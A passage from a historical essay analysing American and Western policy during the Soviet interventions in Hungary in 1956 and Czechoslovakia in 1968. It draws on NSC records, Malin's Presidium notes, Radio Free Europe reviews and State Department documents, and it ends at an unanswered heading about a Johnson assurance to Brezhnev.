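The Assembly did send a UN force to Egypt. The outcomes differed largely because Washington could withhold emergency oil from Britain and France but had no similar hold over the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that the meeting on 8 November began with oil and moved on to Hungary later, when Allen Dulles reported on the situation there. Ships sunk in the Suez Canal and sabotage of the pipeline from Iraq had left Western Europe facing an oil shortage of at least 10 to 15 per cent. Treasury Secretary Humphrey wanted to hold back emergency shipments until Britain and France complied with the UN, and Eisenhower agreed to consider the shipping plan only once there was a cease-fire and a UN force in place.

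### Landa's defence of American caution

Washington's inaction quickly drew harsh criticism. A few months later, a bipartisan group from Congress complained that the leader of the free world had "stood by". The National Security Archive (2017), which published Landa's study, contrasts it with Hungarian, American and other accounts that accuse American policymakers of cynicism, hypocrisy and obliviousness. Landa argues that officials were better prepared for unrest than their critics allow, since they had expected trouble in Poland and Hungary and had agreed with their allies on how to handle it. Their caution helped to avert a military clash between East and West, which he thinks would probably have been far worse than the loss of Hungarian democracy.

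Landa's verdict on the use of force is convincing. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the air force, told a Pentagon meeting on 5 November that Moscow could not accept satellite governments outside the Warsaw Pact, and that the United States could not help "unless we are willing to risk a full scale atomic war". His view fits the intelligence estimate, which listed actions that Moscow was unlikely to answer by raising the risk of war but specifically excluded open intervention from them. American troops would also have had to cross neutral or hostile territory to fight an enemy with far shorter supply lines.

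Landa is less persuasive when he writes that the policy nearly succeeded. The revolution did nearly succeed, but American planners had thought it impossible. Landa accepts that they had made no plans for one, though he adds that apparently no other government had either. During the crisis, Pentagon staff complained that NSC 5608/1 gave too little guidance on what to do if a satellite revolted. Roger Ernst, a Pentagon planner, said afterwards that he felt "soiled" by American inaction. He believed that if the Council had adopted the Planning Board's paper on 1 November, the United States could have saved either a free Hungary or more of its people. That was probably too hopeful, because the Soviet army attacked three days later.

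If a bargain was possible at all, it had to come sooner. Landa blames Eisenhower for not pursuing the matter after 26 October, and suggests that an attractive proposal might have changed the outcome if it had reached Moscow by 28 or 29 October, though he admits this is speculation. The Presidium did decide on 30 October to withdraw its forces, then reversed itself a day later, so the question was briefly open. Khrushchev argued that the West would take leaving for weakness, and a matching American withdrawal might have made that argument less persuasive. But the intelligence agencies concluded a few weeks later, in the State Department's *Probable Developments in Soviet-Satellite Relations*, that Soviet leaders would not seriously consider giving up their dominant position in the satellites. NATO would also have had to agree within days to weaken the forces that made the American guarantee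 believable.

The offer would therefore probably have failed. But Washington never judged it on those grounds, because the Council put the paper aside without reading Stassen's case against the Chiefs' objections. The administration seems to have recognised the lack of planning as a fault. After 4 November it prepared a contingency paper in case the Soviet Union attacked Poland.

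## Hungary 1956: what Western signals told Moscow and the Hungarians

Some historians argue that the United States told the Soviet leaders it had no military interest in Hungary, and that the leaders took this as a "green light" to invade. The dates seem to fit this argument. Ambassador Bohlen passed on the assurance in Moscow on the evening of 30 October, and the next morning the Presidium gave up its plan to withdraw and decided to crush the revolution.

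If these historians are right, American conduct helped to cause the invasion rather than only failing to prevent it. Whether they are right also affects what kind of concession the West had made. If Moscow needed an American assurance before it acted, Washington gave Hungary up during the crisis itself. If the assurance made no difference, Soviet leaders either already took Western restraint for granted or had reasons to invade that outweighed the risk.

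### From Dallas to the Kremlin reception

On 27 October, Dulles gave a speech that Eisenhower had approved the day before. According to the State Department's *Address by the Secretary of State Before the Dallas Council* (1956), Dulles said that the United States had no ulterior purpose in wanting the satellites to be independent and did not see them as "potential military allies".

Most of his remarks about Eastern Europe were much less reassuring to Moscow. He called Soviet rule an "unnatural tyranny" and praised the Hungarians who were facing Red Army tanks. He said that people who enjoyed liberty in peace had a "solemn duty" to see that those now dying for it did not die in vain. He limited that duty to "all truly helpful means", and the only help he described was economic.

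At 8 a.m. on 29 October, Dulles telephoned Eisenhower to suggest that Bohlen bring the statement to the Soviet government's attention at the highest possible level. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956) records that Eisenhower agreed. Dulles was sure the Presidium was divided and that some members wanted to return to Stalin's methods. He also said the United States must do nothing that would look to the satellites "as though we were selling them out".

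According to the study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Dulles then told Bohlen to quote the passage to Soviet leaders, including Zhukov, and to keep the approach private. The American legation in Budapest also assumed that the Presidium was divided, but on the same day it gave the State Department the opposite advice, warning that a "weak-kneed" Western reaction would help the hard-liners.

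Bohlen doubted that the message would do much good, because he had just talked to Zhukov. According to his report, the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Zhukov justified the first intervention by saying that the Warsaw Pact existed to protect socialist governments from any threat. When Bohlen objected that nothing in its text allowed intervention in a member's internal affairs, Zhukov replied that the pact "envisaged" such action. Moscow made a similar claim publicly in 1968. Zhukov also boasted of Soviet restraint in Poland, where he said there had been enough troops to crush the Poles "like flies".

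At a Kremlin reception on the evening of 30 October, Bohlen took Molotov and Zhukov aside and translated the passage from memory. He avoided Khrushchev and Bulganin because journalists were watching. Molotov said only that he would look up the speech. Zhukov found the passage hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's encouragement of the rebels, which he regarded as interference in Hungary's affairs.

*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (Bohlen, 1956) also records Zhukov telling Bohlen at the reception that Soviet forces already had orders to leave Budapest. Zhukov gestured impatiently, as if to say that the Hungarians could deal with the situation themselves. Bohlen found the Soviet leaders "noticeably more glum" than the day before. He reported that Molotov was convinced Washington had colluded with Britain and France and could have stopped Israel from attacking Egypt. Molotov was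 wrong, but his belief made him unlikely to trust an American promise of good faith.

### How the Presidium changed its mind

Vladimir Malin, the head of the Soviet party's General Department, took notes at the Presidium's meetings. The Cold War International History Project describes his notes as the only known contemporaneous record of the sessions that decided Hungary's fate.

On 28 October, members of the Soviet Communist Party's Presidium argued over how far to trust their envoys in Budapest, Anastas Mikoyan and Mikhail Suslov, but agreed to support Nagy's government, according to the Presidium's notes. Bulganin warned that otherwise they would have to occupy Hungary, which he called a "dubious venture". Khrushchev asked what they would do if Hungary ended up with a government that was not on their side and wanted the troops out.

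Two days later the CPSU CC Presidium went further and approved the declaration offering negotiations over Soviet troops in Eastern Europe. Zhukov said that the army should leave Budapest and, if necessary, all of Hungary. Maksim Saburov, an economic planner, said it was impossible to lead against the will of the people. Khrushchev concluded that the Presidium was unanimous. Later that day he told a visiting Chinese delegation that there were two paths: military occupation, or withdrawal and negotiation.

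On 31 October Khrushchev chose occupation. According to Malin's notes of the CPSU CC Presidium meeting, he argued that a withdrawal would encourage the Americans, British and French, who would see it as weakness and go on the offensive. He said the Soviet party would not accept it either, and added, "To Egypt they will then add Hungary." Saburov objected that the discussion was pointless after the previous day's session and that the new course would vindicate NATO, but Malin also listed him among those who agreed. Molotov dismissed the decision to withdraw as "only a compromise". Zhukov, who had been ready to leave Hungary the day before, was told to plan the operation.

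### Did the American assurance matter?

Malin's notes for 31 October do not record anyone mentioning Bohlen's message. Dulles had meant the message to make withdrawal easier by promising that the United States would not turn an independent Hungary into an ally. A Soviet leader who believed him would have had less reason to fear that the West would "add" Hungary to its gains. Khrushchev gave that fear as a reason to stay, so either he had not heard the assurance or he did not believe it.

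Other Soviet officials had not found the Dallas speech reassuring. At the Security Council on 28 October, the Soviet representative, Arkady Sobolev, claimed that Dulles had called for the replacement of the Hungarian government. Later in the crisis, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow predicted that the Soviets were "unlikely to be impressed" by such promises, because the United States would gain politically from a Soviet withdrawal whether or not it had any military interest in Hungary.

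The green-light thesis does not depend on Bohlen's message. In his television interview of 21 October, Dulles had all but ruled out sending troops, and in another broadcast a week later Defence Secretary Wilson ruled out military involvement in Hungary. Soviet leaders could have concluded from these statements that an invasion would be safe. On 31 October Khrushchev, evidently confident, said that there would be "no large-scale war".

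But Western restraint was just as visible on 30 October, when the Presidium decided to withdraw. Malin's notes of 28 and 30 October record no one arguing for withdrawal because the West might fight. So restraint made an invasion less dangerous, but it does not explain why the Presidium changed its mind overnight.

Moscow had received at least one signal that the West might intervene. On 28 October Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, reported from Budapest that two departing American legation employees had predicted a "second Korea", with UN troops intervening if the uprising was not put down quickly. The men were actually diplomatic couriers, and Landa found no sign that the legation had even discussed such a plan. He doubts that Soviet leaders feared a Western attack. If any of them took the report seriously, it gave them a reason to act fast rather than stay out.

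Eisenhower repeated the assurance in a broadcast on the evening of 31 October (Teaching American History, *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, 1956). By then the Presidium had decided to invade.

### Suez as a reason for restraint, then for force

Egypt came up on both sides of the Presidium's debate about Hungary. On 28 October, the day before Israel attacked, Khrushchev said that the British and French were in "a real mess in Egypt" and that the Soviet Union should not be caught in the same company. He meant their political troubles since Nasser had nationalised the Suez Canal. By shooting Hungarians, the Soviet government would lose the chance to pose as the defender of small nations against colonial powers.

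Three days later, Khrushchev thought the West was about to win in Egypt and that retreating from Hungary would give it a second victory. Mark Kramer, who translated and annotated the notes, dates the first British and French air raids to early that morning and writes that the early reports exaggerated their success. In most accounts, the bombing began at dusk, after the Presidium had met. If they are right, Khrushchev was reacting to the Israeli advance and the Anglo-French ultimatum, which were enough to alarm a government that had been arming Nasser.

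So Suez influenced the decision by making withdrawal look like part of a larger Soviet defeat. The more familiar charge against Britain and France, that they made it easier for Moscow to intervene by distracting and dividing the West, is harder to show. Malin did not record anyone saying that the West was too busy or too divided to respond. But the attack split the Western governments and weakened their protests, and Dulles saw the damage at once. In a telephone call with Eisenhower on 30 October, recorded in the State Department's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30*, he called it a "great tragedy" that this was happening "just when the whole Soviet fabric is collapsing".

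If any Western action pushed Moscow towards invasion, it was the attack on Egypt rather than the American message. But Suez mattered only because Moscow was already losing control of Hungary. If the Hungarian communists had still controlled the country, as Gomułka controlled Poland, Khrushchev would not have had to fear a second defeat after Egypt.

### The collapse of communist rule in Hungary

On 28 October the Presidium had hoped that Nagy could calm the country while keeping it communist. On the afternoon of 30 October Nagy announced the return of a multi-party system, and the same day a new council of Hungarian army officers and others demanded that Soviet troops leave the whole country. Molotov told his colleagues that an "anti-revolutionary" government had taken over, but he still favoured negotiating with it. The Presidium therefore did not reverse course as soon as it learned of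 the collapse.

It had more effect the next morning. Landa overstates the case in writing that nobody at the meeting on 31 October mentioned events inside Hungary. Malin's notes record a remark that the Soviets had tried to meet the Hungarians halfway, but "there is not now any government". Yekaterina Furtseva said that things had gone too far, and Pyotr Pospelov proposed telling the public that Moscow would not let socialism in Hungary be strangled. Pospelov was suggesting propaganda, but his colleagues plainly thought they were losing the country.

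Nagy made this clearer in a speech on 31 October, saying that his government had opened negotiations on leaving the Warsaw Pact. Kramer notes that Moscow promptly heard about the speech by telephone, and thinks it could have helped change Khrushchev's mind. The news may not have arrived before Khrushchev spoke to the Presidium.

Nagy's formal declaration of neutrality cannot have caused the Soviet decision to invade, because he made it on 1 November, the day after the decision. He was protesting against the arrival of fresh Soviet troops, which were already moving under the new plan. The notes of the CPSU CC Presidium for 2 November show the leadership hearing about the declaration. People who blame Nagy for provoking the attack by leaving the Warsaw Pact are therefore mistaken about the order of events, although his earlier talk of leaving may have counted against him.

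The declaration could still have made the decision harder to reverse a second time. Mikoyan, who had been in Budapest on 31 October, returned to Moscow and argued for delay. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he told the Presidium on 1 November that they still had three days to think it over, though it would be "a different matter" if Hungary became a base for imperialism. Others at the meeting wanted to use force to keep Hungary in the bloc and stop the revolt from spreading.

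Fear that the unrest would spread is less prominent in the notes of the previous two days. On 30 October the foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, spoke of widespread anti-Soviet feeling and a crisis in relations with all the people's democracies. Zhukov considered the troops in East Germany and Poland a more serious matter than those in Hungary. But both men concluded that day that Moscow should make concessions. Concern for the rest of the bloc could thus support either repression or retreat, depending on which the leaders thought would do less damage there.

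### Weakness, and the gaps in Malin's notes

Khrushchev talked most about how a withdrawal would look. He argued that the imperialists would see it as weakness and that the party at home would not accept it. Landa concludes that loss of prestige was the main motive, and the notes support this, provided that prestige is not treated as separate from events in Hungary and Egypt. Withdrawal would have looked much less weak if Nagy had kept Hungary communist and allied to Moscow, or if the West had not seemed to be winning in Egypt. By the morning of 31 October, neither condition held.

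An American promise about alliances did nothing to solve this problem, because the Soviet leadership would have looked just as weak after losing a neutral Hungary as after losing one that might later join NATO.

Malin was not a stenographer. He left sentences unfinished and missed some things altogether. On 3 November, for example, Khrushchev opened a meeting with a statement that Malin did not write down (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1956). Historians know of it only because Imre Horváth, a Hungarian official in the room, took his own notes. Molotov and Zhukov, the two men who had heard Bohlen's message, attended the meeting on 31 October. They could have reported the message in words that Malin left out, or told Khrushchev privately beforehand.

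The notes also don't show why Khrushchev changed his mind before the meeting. The reasons he gave there were ones he thought would persuade his colleagues. China may also have influenced him. On 30 October Liu Shaoqi, the head of the Chinese delegation, said that Soviet troops must remain in Hungary and Budapest. Kramer doubts that this explains the reversal, because most other evidence suggests that the Chinese changed their position only after the Soviet decision.

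The green-light thesis therefore has little support beyond the timing, though the evidence does not disprove it. The message could have confirmed what Khrushchev already believed about American intentions, but it probably did not give him a reason to invade.

### Radio Free Europe and what Hungarians expected

Hungarians heard about American policy largely from foreign radio. Radio Free Europe, staffed by émigrés, broadcast to them in Hungarian from Munich. It presented itself as a private station, but the CIA funded it through the Free Europe Committee in New York.

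At the start of the revolution, the CIA gave Radio Free Europe cautious advice. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Guidance for Radio Free Europe Broadcasts* (1956) summarises instructions of 25 October to make extensive use of an Eisenhower statement on keeping the spirit of freedom alive and to avoid judging Nagy too early. The Hungarian broadcasters nevertheless attacked Nagy bitterly, largely because they blamed him for calling in Soviet troops. The archive's *Rethinking the Role of Free Europe Committee and Radio Free Europe* (1956) reports that CIA officials noted in December that the Free Europe Committee had failed to forward some instructions on broadcast policy to Munich.

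Several programmes gave the insurgents tactical advice, including how to fight tanks. The most damaging broadcast went out on 4 November, after the second Soviet attack had begun. In a review of the foreign press, the station quoted a London *Observer* report that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians could hold out for a few days. The broadcaster added that Western capitals expected some practical sign of support at any hour.

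William Griffith, the station's political adviser, reviewed the scripts in December and found few outright breaches of policy, though he singled out that press review as a serious one. He was judging his own organisation, but the West German government, on whose territory the station operated, made a separate inquiry. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer announced in January 1957 that the station had not promised armed Western help, but that some of its remarks had been open to misinterpretation. A station can lead desperate listeners to expect military help without promising it, particularly if it also teaches them how to fight.

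Surveys of refugees that winter found that most had expected some kind of Western help, and many had expected military help. Their answers may be skewed, because people who fled west were probably more likely than others to have trusted Western radio, and they answered after the defeat, when many felt betrayed. The surveys are still good evidence that the expectation was common, but weaker evidence of where it came from.

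Hungarians who expected Western help did not necessarily revolt because of it. Landa reproduces a survey, presumably also of refugees, that asked what had made Hungarians willing to attempt an uprising. Of 1,107 responses, 40 per cent named the example of Poland as the most important reason. Another 18 per cent named the rehabilitation of victims including László Rajk, a communist minister executed after a show trial in 1949, and 12 per cent named the Soviet denunciation of Stalin. Western encouragement came fourth with 11 per cent, and a further 13 per cent ranked it as the second most important reason. By these figures, it contributed to the revolt but did not start it. The survey does not show how many people kept fighting after 4 November because they thought help was coming.

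Landa believes news from the UN misled Hungarians more than anything Radio Free Europe said. Western stations reported that the UN was discussing Hungary and acting to stop the war in Egypt. A listener in Budapest could reasonably have expected the UN to do the same for Hungary. This explanation fits the first days of November better than the last days of October, when the UN had not yet acted on either crisis.

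### How the same policy reassured Moscow and raised hopes in Budapest

American officials saw no conflict between supporting Eastern Europe's freedom and refusing to fight for it. Dulles included both positions in his Dallas speech, but he had Bohlen pass only the denial of military interest to Moscow. Hungarians heard much more about the support than about the refusal to fight. On 23 October Eisenhower said in a campaign speech that the United States had a mission to help freedom-loving peoples who wanted its aid and could use it. His officials thought he was offering economic aid. Two nights later he told a rally that America had never forgotten the peoples of Eastern Europe and never would.

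Both men were also talking to American voters, who would vote on 6 November. When Dulles urged the British to bring Hungary before the Security Council, he warned them that the emotional reaction in the United States would be serious. A blunt public statement that no help was coming would have clashed with four years of talk about liberation and looked like the sell-out that Dulles had warned Eisenhower against.

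Students in a town in north-west Hungary did learn in time, from contacts along the Austrian border, that NATO military aid was "hopelessly out of the question". The British Foreign Office suggested delaying the UN debate until mid-November, partly to assure Moscow that the West would not intervene. It called this the kindest message the West could give the rebels. Casardi, by contrast, had wanted NATO to keep Moscow unsure of the West's intentions.

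Casardi assumed that uncertainty about Western intentions would hold Moscow back. Khrushchev's confidence on 31 October suggests that it did little to restrain him. Telling the Hungarians plainly that no Western troops would come would probably not have made an invasion much more likely, and it might have led fewer of them to go on fighting after 4 November. Western officials could not have known this, because the Presidium's deliberations were secret and Moscow had just published an offer to negotiate.

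## Czechoslovakia 1968: the invasion and the Western response

When Czechoslovakia, another Soviet ally, began reforms in 1968, American officials were careful not to encourage them. The reformers kept the Communist Party in power and never proposed leaving the Warsaw Pact. Moscow invaded anyway, so neither Western restraint nor loyalty to the alliance could protect a state whose internal politics Soviet leaders found unacceptable.

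### From the Action Programme to the invasion

On 5 January 1968 the Czechoslovak party replaced its unpopular leader, Antonín Novotný, with Alexander Dubček, whom Soviet leaders hardly knew. Dubček relaxed censorship, and newspapers began to discuss subjects such as past Soviet interference in the country. In April the party adopted an Action Programme. According to a confidential NATO assessment written after the invasion, the programme promised freedom of speech and the press, a stronger National Assembly, equal rights for Czechs and Slovaks, and the rehabilitation of people wronged in the 1950s. In June the Assembly abolished advance censorship, and the party called a special congress for 9 September, where the reformers expected to consolidate their control.

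Soviet leaders and their allies first confronted Dubček at a meeting in Dresden on 23 March. Mastny (2005) reports in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?* that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, complained of turmoil in the Czechoslovak army and public criticism of the Soviet alliance. On 4 April the Politburo, as the Presidium was now called, authorised the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, to prepare for possible intervention. Grechko issued the first secret orders four days later.

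The earliest recorded proposal for an occupation that Mastny found came from Gomułka, who had talked Khrushchev out of using force in Poland in 1956. In April Gomułka told the Warsaw Pact's Soviet commander that the alliance should consider occupying Czechoslovakia, because disorder in the Czechoslovak army had left the border with West Germany "practically open". He advised against using East German troops.

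Over the next three months Soviet leaders tried to make Dubček reverse course without an invasion. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, spent ten days in the country in May. In June the Warsaw Pact held exercises there, and the foreign troops were slow to leave. In mid-July the Soviet, East German, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian leaders met in Warsaw without the Czechoslovaks and sent them a letter calling the situation "unacceptable". They demanded control of the media and an end to political organisations that opposed socialism.

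The two sides seemed to reach a compromise in talks at Čierna, on the Soviet border, and then with the other four allies at Bratislava on 3 August. The American embassy in Prague thought Dubček had faced down a Soviet threat of force, according to its *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State*. But it warned that Moscow could later justify intervention by citing the Bratislava declaration, which made defending the achievements of socialism every member's international duty.

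Dubček then tried to slow the reforms. His government banned spontaneous outdoor meetings, introduced voluntary press censorship and closed the office of a general who had angered Moscow by proposing changes to the Warsaw Pact. Brezhnev wanted much more. On 13 August he telephoned Dubček and accused him of "outright deceit" (National Security Archive, *Transcript of Leonid Brezhnev's Telephone Conversation with Alexander Dubček*, 1998). The Politburo made its final decision to invade on 17 August, three weeks before the special congress.

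Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops entered Czechoslovakia late on 20 August. Nearly all the East German units assigned to the operation stayed on their own side of the border. On 23 August General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the force at 19 to 24 divisions, or 190,000 to 250,000 men, according to State Department records. More troops followed, and some later estimates reach half a million. Wheeler said that this was far more than the Soviets needed to deal with the Czechs, and that the operation closely followed a command exercise held from 13 to 20 August.

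The Czechoslovak army did not fight, and Prague radio told people not to resist. Crowds argued with the invading soldiers, blocked roads and removed street signs. By a widely cited Czech count, 137 civilians had died because of the occupation by the end of the year, many of them shot or hit by military vehicles.

The political side of the operation went badly at first. Soviet troops seized Dubček and other leaders and took them to the Soviet Union, but Moscow could not assemble a replacement government, so it brought the captives to the Kremlin for talks. On 26 August nearly all the Czechoslovaks present signed a protocol that committed them to undo much of the reform. Soviet forces stayed under a treaty signed in October, and Dubček lost the party leadership the following April.

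### The Brezhnev Doctrine

Moscow first justified the invasion by claiming that the Czechoslovak government had asked for it. A group of hard-line party officials had secretly appealed to Brezhnev for help, but they did not speak for the government. The party leadership condemned the invasion that night, and Prague radio announced that the president, the prime minister and Dubček had not known the troops were coming.

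In the following weeks Soviet leaders turned to a broader argument, that socialist states may intervene where socialism in one of them is in danger. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, published it on 26 September, and Brezhnev repeated it in Warsaw in November. Westerners called it the Brezhnev Doctrine. Kramer (1999), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, notes that Soviet officials did not use the name until 1989.

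Soviet writers justified the invasion by arguing that the fate of each communist country affected all the others, so a threat to socialism in Czechoslovakia also concerned the Soviet Union and Poland. They redefined Czechoslovakia's sovereignty as its sovereignty as a socialist state, which meant that anyone who tried to end socialism there was attacking it. By this definition, the invading troops were defending Czechoslovak independence. They dismissed the ordinary legal rule against intervention as "abstract" because it ignored the class struggle.

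Moscow also claimed the right to decide what counted as socialism. A member state could therefore lose its protection against invasion by adopting policies that Soviet leaders thought would weaken communist rule, even if it stayed in the Warsaw Pact and threatened no one. Kramer considers the doctrine a statement of attitudes that Moscow had held since Stalin's time. Zhukov had told Bohlen much the same in 1956.

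The doctrine brought Moscow close to admitting openly that it had a sphere of influence. Soviet leaders avoided the embarrassment that Keal identified by presenting the limits on their allies' freedom as duties that all socialist states owed one another. But no Western government accepted the doctrine.

Soviet leaders used ideological language, but Kramer finds that Politburo records show equally strong military concerns. In May the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that Czechoslovakia was becoming "a second Romania" and that this would be enough to bring down the Warsaw Pact. Romania was an ally that had been defying Moscow in foreign policy. Brezhnev told the Czechoslovaks that the weakening of their army could not be a purely internal matter.

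Mastny gives military worries less weight, at least early in the year. He calls Brezhnev's complaints at Dresden spurious and points out that Dubček had just supported Moscow against Romania at an alliance meeting in Sofia. The two accounts mostly concern different months, and both could be right if Soviet leaders came to doubt Dubček's reliability as the reforms went on. Llewellyn Thompson, by then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Soviet leaders had a more immediate fear, having concluded that Dubček could not control the reformers and that the consequences would spread to other communist states and even the Soviet Union.

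### American silence and one protest in July

The Johnson administration had been trying to loosen Eastern Europe's ties to Moscow through trade and limited economic aid, a policy it called bridge building. It welcomed the Czechoslovak reforms but did little to support them. The State Department's *Selection and Editorial Policies*, a historians' preface to its published documents, describes the administration as "an interested observer" and the reformers as "fundamentally hostile" to the United States. The reformers were still communists, and their country was a leading supplier of arms to North Vietnam.

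American officials also thought open support would harm the reformers. On 10 August President Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk briefed Richard Nixon, the Republican presidential candidate, at Johnson's Texas ranch. Nixon suggested expressing public sympathy and saying no more, and Rusk agreed. "Don't give the Russians a pretext for action," he said, according to State Department notes. He added that the administration had been tough on Moscow in private.

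The main evidence of private toughness is a protest Rusk made on 22 July to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that day, it was the first time any American official had formally raised Czechoslovakia with Dobrynin. Rusk called him in because Soviet newspapers and radio had accused the Pentagon, the CIA and West Germany of plotting in the country and had reported the discovery of hidden weapons. Rusk said that the accusations were false and that a Bulgarian account made it sound as though someone had planted one of the caches.

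Rusk stressed that the United States had been restrained and had not wished to involve itself. He wondered aloud whether the propaganda was meant to prepare a pretext for action against Czechoslovakia. He said any such action would have a very negative effect on U.S.-Soviet relations. He also mentioned Thomas Jefferson and the right of peoples to run their own affairs. Dobrynin denied that anyone was preparing a pretext and promised to report the conversation to Moscow.

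Rusk had given only a weak warning. He spent much of the meeting defending the United States against a false charge, and he named no specific penalty for an invasion. Dobrynin could reasonably have told Moscow that Washington would be angry but would stay out.

A conversation on 19 August, the day before the invasion, would have strengthened that impression. At a dinner that Rusk gave on the presidential yacht, Eugene Rostow, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told Dobrynin that the Soviet decisions at Čierna seemed wise. Rostow said that Washington had tried not to complicate the problem, and Dobrynin replied that Moscow appreciated it. Neither man mentioned force, according to the State Department record.

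Soviet leaders blamed foreign plotters despite the silence, so it did not deprive Moscow of a pretext. It may still have made the charge less believable abroad and spared the reformers from answering for American statements. But it also gave Moscow more reason to expect the West to stand aside. NATO's Senior Political Committee later concluded that Soviet leaders had very probably seen no significant risk of a military confrontation with the West.

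### The evening of 20 August

Shortly after 7 p.m. on 20 August, Dobrynin asked to see Johnson, and he came to the Cabinet Room at 8.15. According to the State Department's *Summary of Meeting*, Johnson began with small talk about a film of his 1967 meeting with Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and offered Dobrynin a Fresca. Dobrynin then read out a message from the Soviet government.

In it, Soviet leaders alleged a conspiracy by internal and external enemies of Czechoslovakia's social order. They said that the country's government had requested military help and that Soviet troops had been ordered to enter. They promised to withdraw the troops once the threat had passed. They wrote that the operation did not affect American state interests and should not harm relations between Moscow and Washington.

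Johnson thanked Dobrynin and said he would discuss the message with Rusk in the morning. He admitted that he had missed a few words, so Walt Rostow, his national security adviser and Eugene's brother, summarised the message for him. Johnson then told Dobrynin that Rusk had explained the American position in July and that "you can rely on it".

Johnson and Dobrynin then discussed a trip that Johnson hoped to make to the Soviet Union in early October. Johnson wanted to announce it at 10 the next morning and asked whether Moscow had approved the text. They also talked about Texas history and the grandchild Johnson was expecting. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that, to his surprise, the president apparently did not grasp the importance of the news at first.

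Johnson had grasped the significance of the invasion by 10.15, when the National Security Council met. According to the State Department's *Notes of Emergency Meeting of the National Security Council*, he called it aggression and asked whether he could still meet Soviet leaders without seeming to condone it. The timing surprised Rusk, because Moscow had just sent friendly messages about the summit and talks on strategic missiles. He thought it showed that the Soviets held the United States "in contempt".

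Rusk thought Washington could do little unless the Czechoslovaks themselves protested. The United States could support them at the UN and through its overseas information service, but Moscow might respond by putting pressure on West Berlin. Rusk recalled that Khrushchev had called Berlin "the testicles of the West". The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviets could interfere with its supply routes whenever they wanted to hurt the West.

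Wheeler ruled out any military response, saying, "We do not have the forces to do it." The notes do not record anyone asking him what forces it would take or proposing to use those already in Europe. Vice President Hubert Humphrey urged caution because the Czechs had "touched the heart of the Communist revolution", and said all one could do was "snort and talk".

The Council agreed on a reply to Dobrynin and dropped the next morning's announcement. Johnson telephoned Nixon at 11.22 and told him that they had "something [on] the order of Hungary on our hands", according to the Miller Center's *Something [on] the Order of Hungary*. At about 11.30 Rusk met Dobrynin again and told him that the United States could not reconcile the supposed Czechoslovak request with the broadcasts from Prague, and that it knew of no outside country planning aggression. The next day Johnson publicly called on the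 Soviet Union to withdraw.

American officials gave further reasons for inaction over the next few days. Johnson told the Cabinet on 22 August that the United States had no commitment to intervene and that doing so would not serve Czech or American interests. Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, said that Washington had no mutual assistance pact with Czechoslovakia but did have an understanding with West Germany. Rusk said that military intervention would mean a world war, and added the next day that the Czechoslovaks had not asked for military help.

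Any one of these reasons might have been enough. Geography was less of an obstacle than it had been with Hungary, because American troops in Bavaria were close to the Czechoslovak border. But those troops would have been fighting for a country whose own army had stayed in its barracks. None of the officials said that Czechoslovakia belonged to Moscow or that the Soviets had a right to invade, but no one suggested that the United States should have been prepared to defend it.

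### Vietnam and the missile talks

By August 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam, and its forces were badly stretched. In January and February communist forces had attacked South Vietnamese cities in the Tet offensive, which turned much of the American public against the war. The American commander then asked for about 200,000 more men. In March General Matthew Ridgway, one of Johnson's outside advisers, warned that the United States lacked the strength to meet a new crisis. Johnson announced that month that he would not run for re-election.

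Fojtek (2008), in *U.S. Foreign Policy Towards Czechoslovakia in 1968*, argues that the diplomacy of the Vietnam War mattered as much as its military demands. Johnson wanted Moscow, which supplied arms to North Vietnam, to help bring Hanoi to serious peace talks. In June Kosygin wrote to him that a complete end to American bombing could produce a breakthrough. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Paris, told Johnson that dialogue with Kosygin, not with the North Vietnamese, would end the war.

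In late July Nixon asked whether Washington could use the Czechoslovak crisis to bargain with the Soviets over Vietnam. Rusk replied that there was "not much room" for dealing with them in that way, even if they invaded. The Vietnam War made it harder for the United States to condemn the invasion. Some American critics, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, compared the invasion with American conduct in Vietnam, and Humphrey told the Cabinet that he was shocked to hear the comparison.

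Vietnam explains why Johnson returned so quickly to dealing with Moscow after the invasion better than it explains why he did not fight for Czechoslovakia. Eisenhower had no comparable war in 1956 and did not fight for Hungary either. Fojtek's conclusion that the Vietnam negotiations "practically prevented any reaction other than a rhetorical one" is therefore probably too strong.

Another reason was that Johnson hoped to use his October summit to open talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons and defences against them, which the two governments had announced in July. Both superpowers had, or were close to having, a second-strike capability: each could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. An agreement might spare them an expensive race to build missiles that neither could safely use. NATO officials thought Moscow valued détente, the easing of tension with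 the West, mainly as a way of living with the United States on this basis.

Within weeks, Johnson began trying to revive the talks. On 13 September Dobrynin asked Walt Rostow whether Washington would make them conditional on a Soviet withdrawal from Czechoslovakia. Rostow said it was setting no conditions and issuing no ultimatums. Three days later George Elsey, an aide to Clifford, told Pentagon colleagues that if the Czechs stayed quiet for a week, Johnson would send Kosygin a message to revive a meeting on strategic weapons and would also seek his help over Vietnam.

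Paul Nitze, the deputy defence secretary, was furious. He said the administration was throwing away an advantage and that courting Kosygin would wreck NATO. Clifford answered that he would take risks anywhere to get Johnson to stop the bombing in Vietnam. Their argument suggests that by mid-September the administration was no longer trying to make Moscow leave Czechoslovakia and was debating how long to wait before talking to Moscow again.

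### Did Johnson give Brezhnev an assurance?

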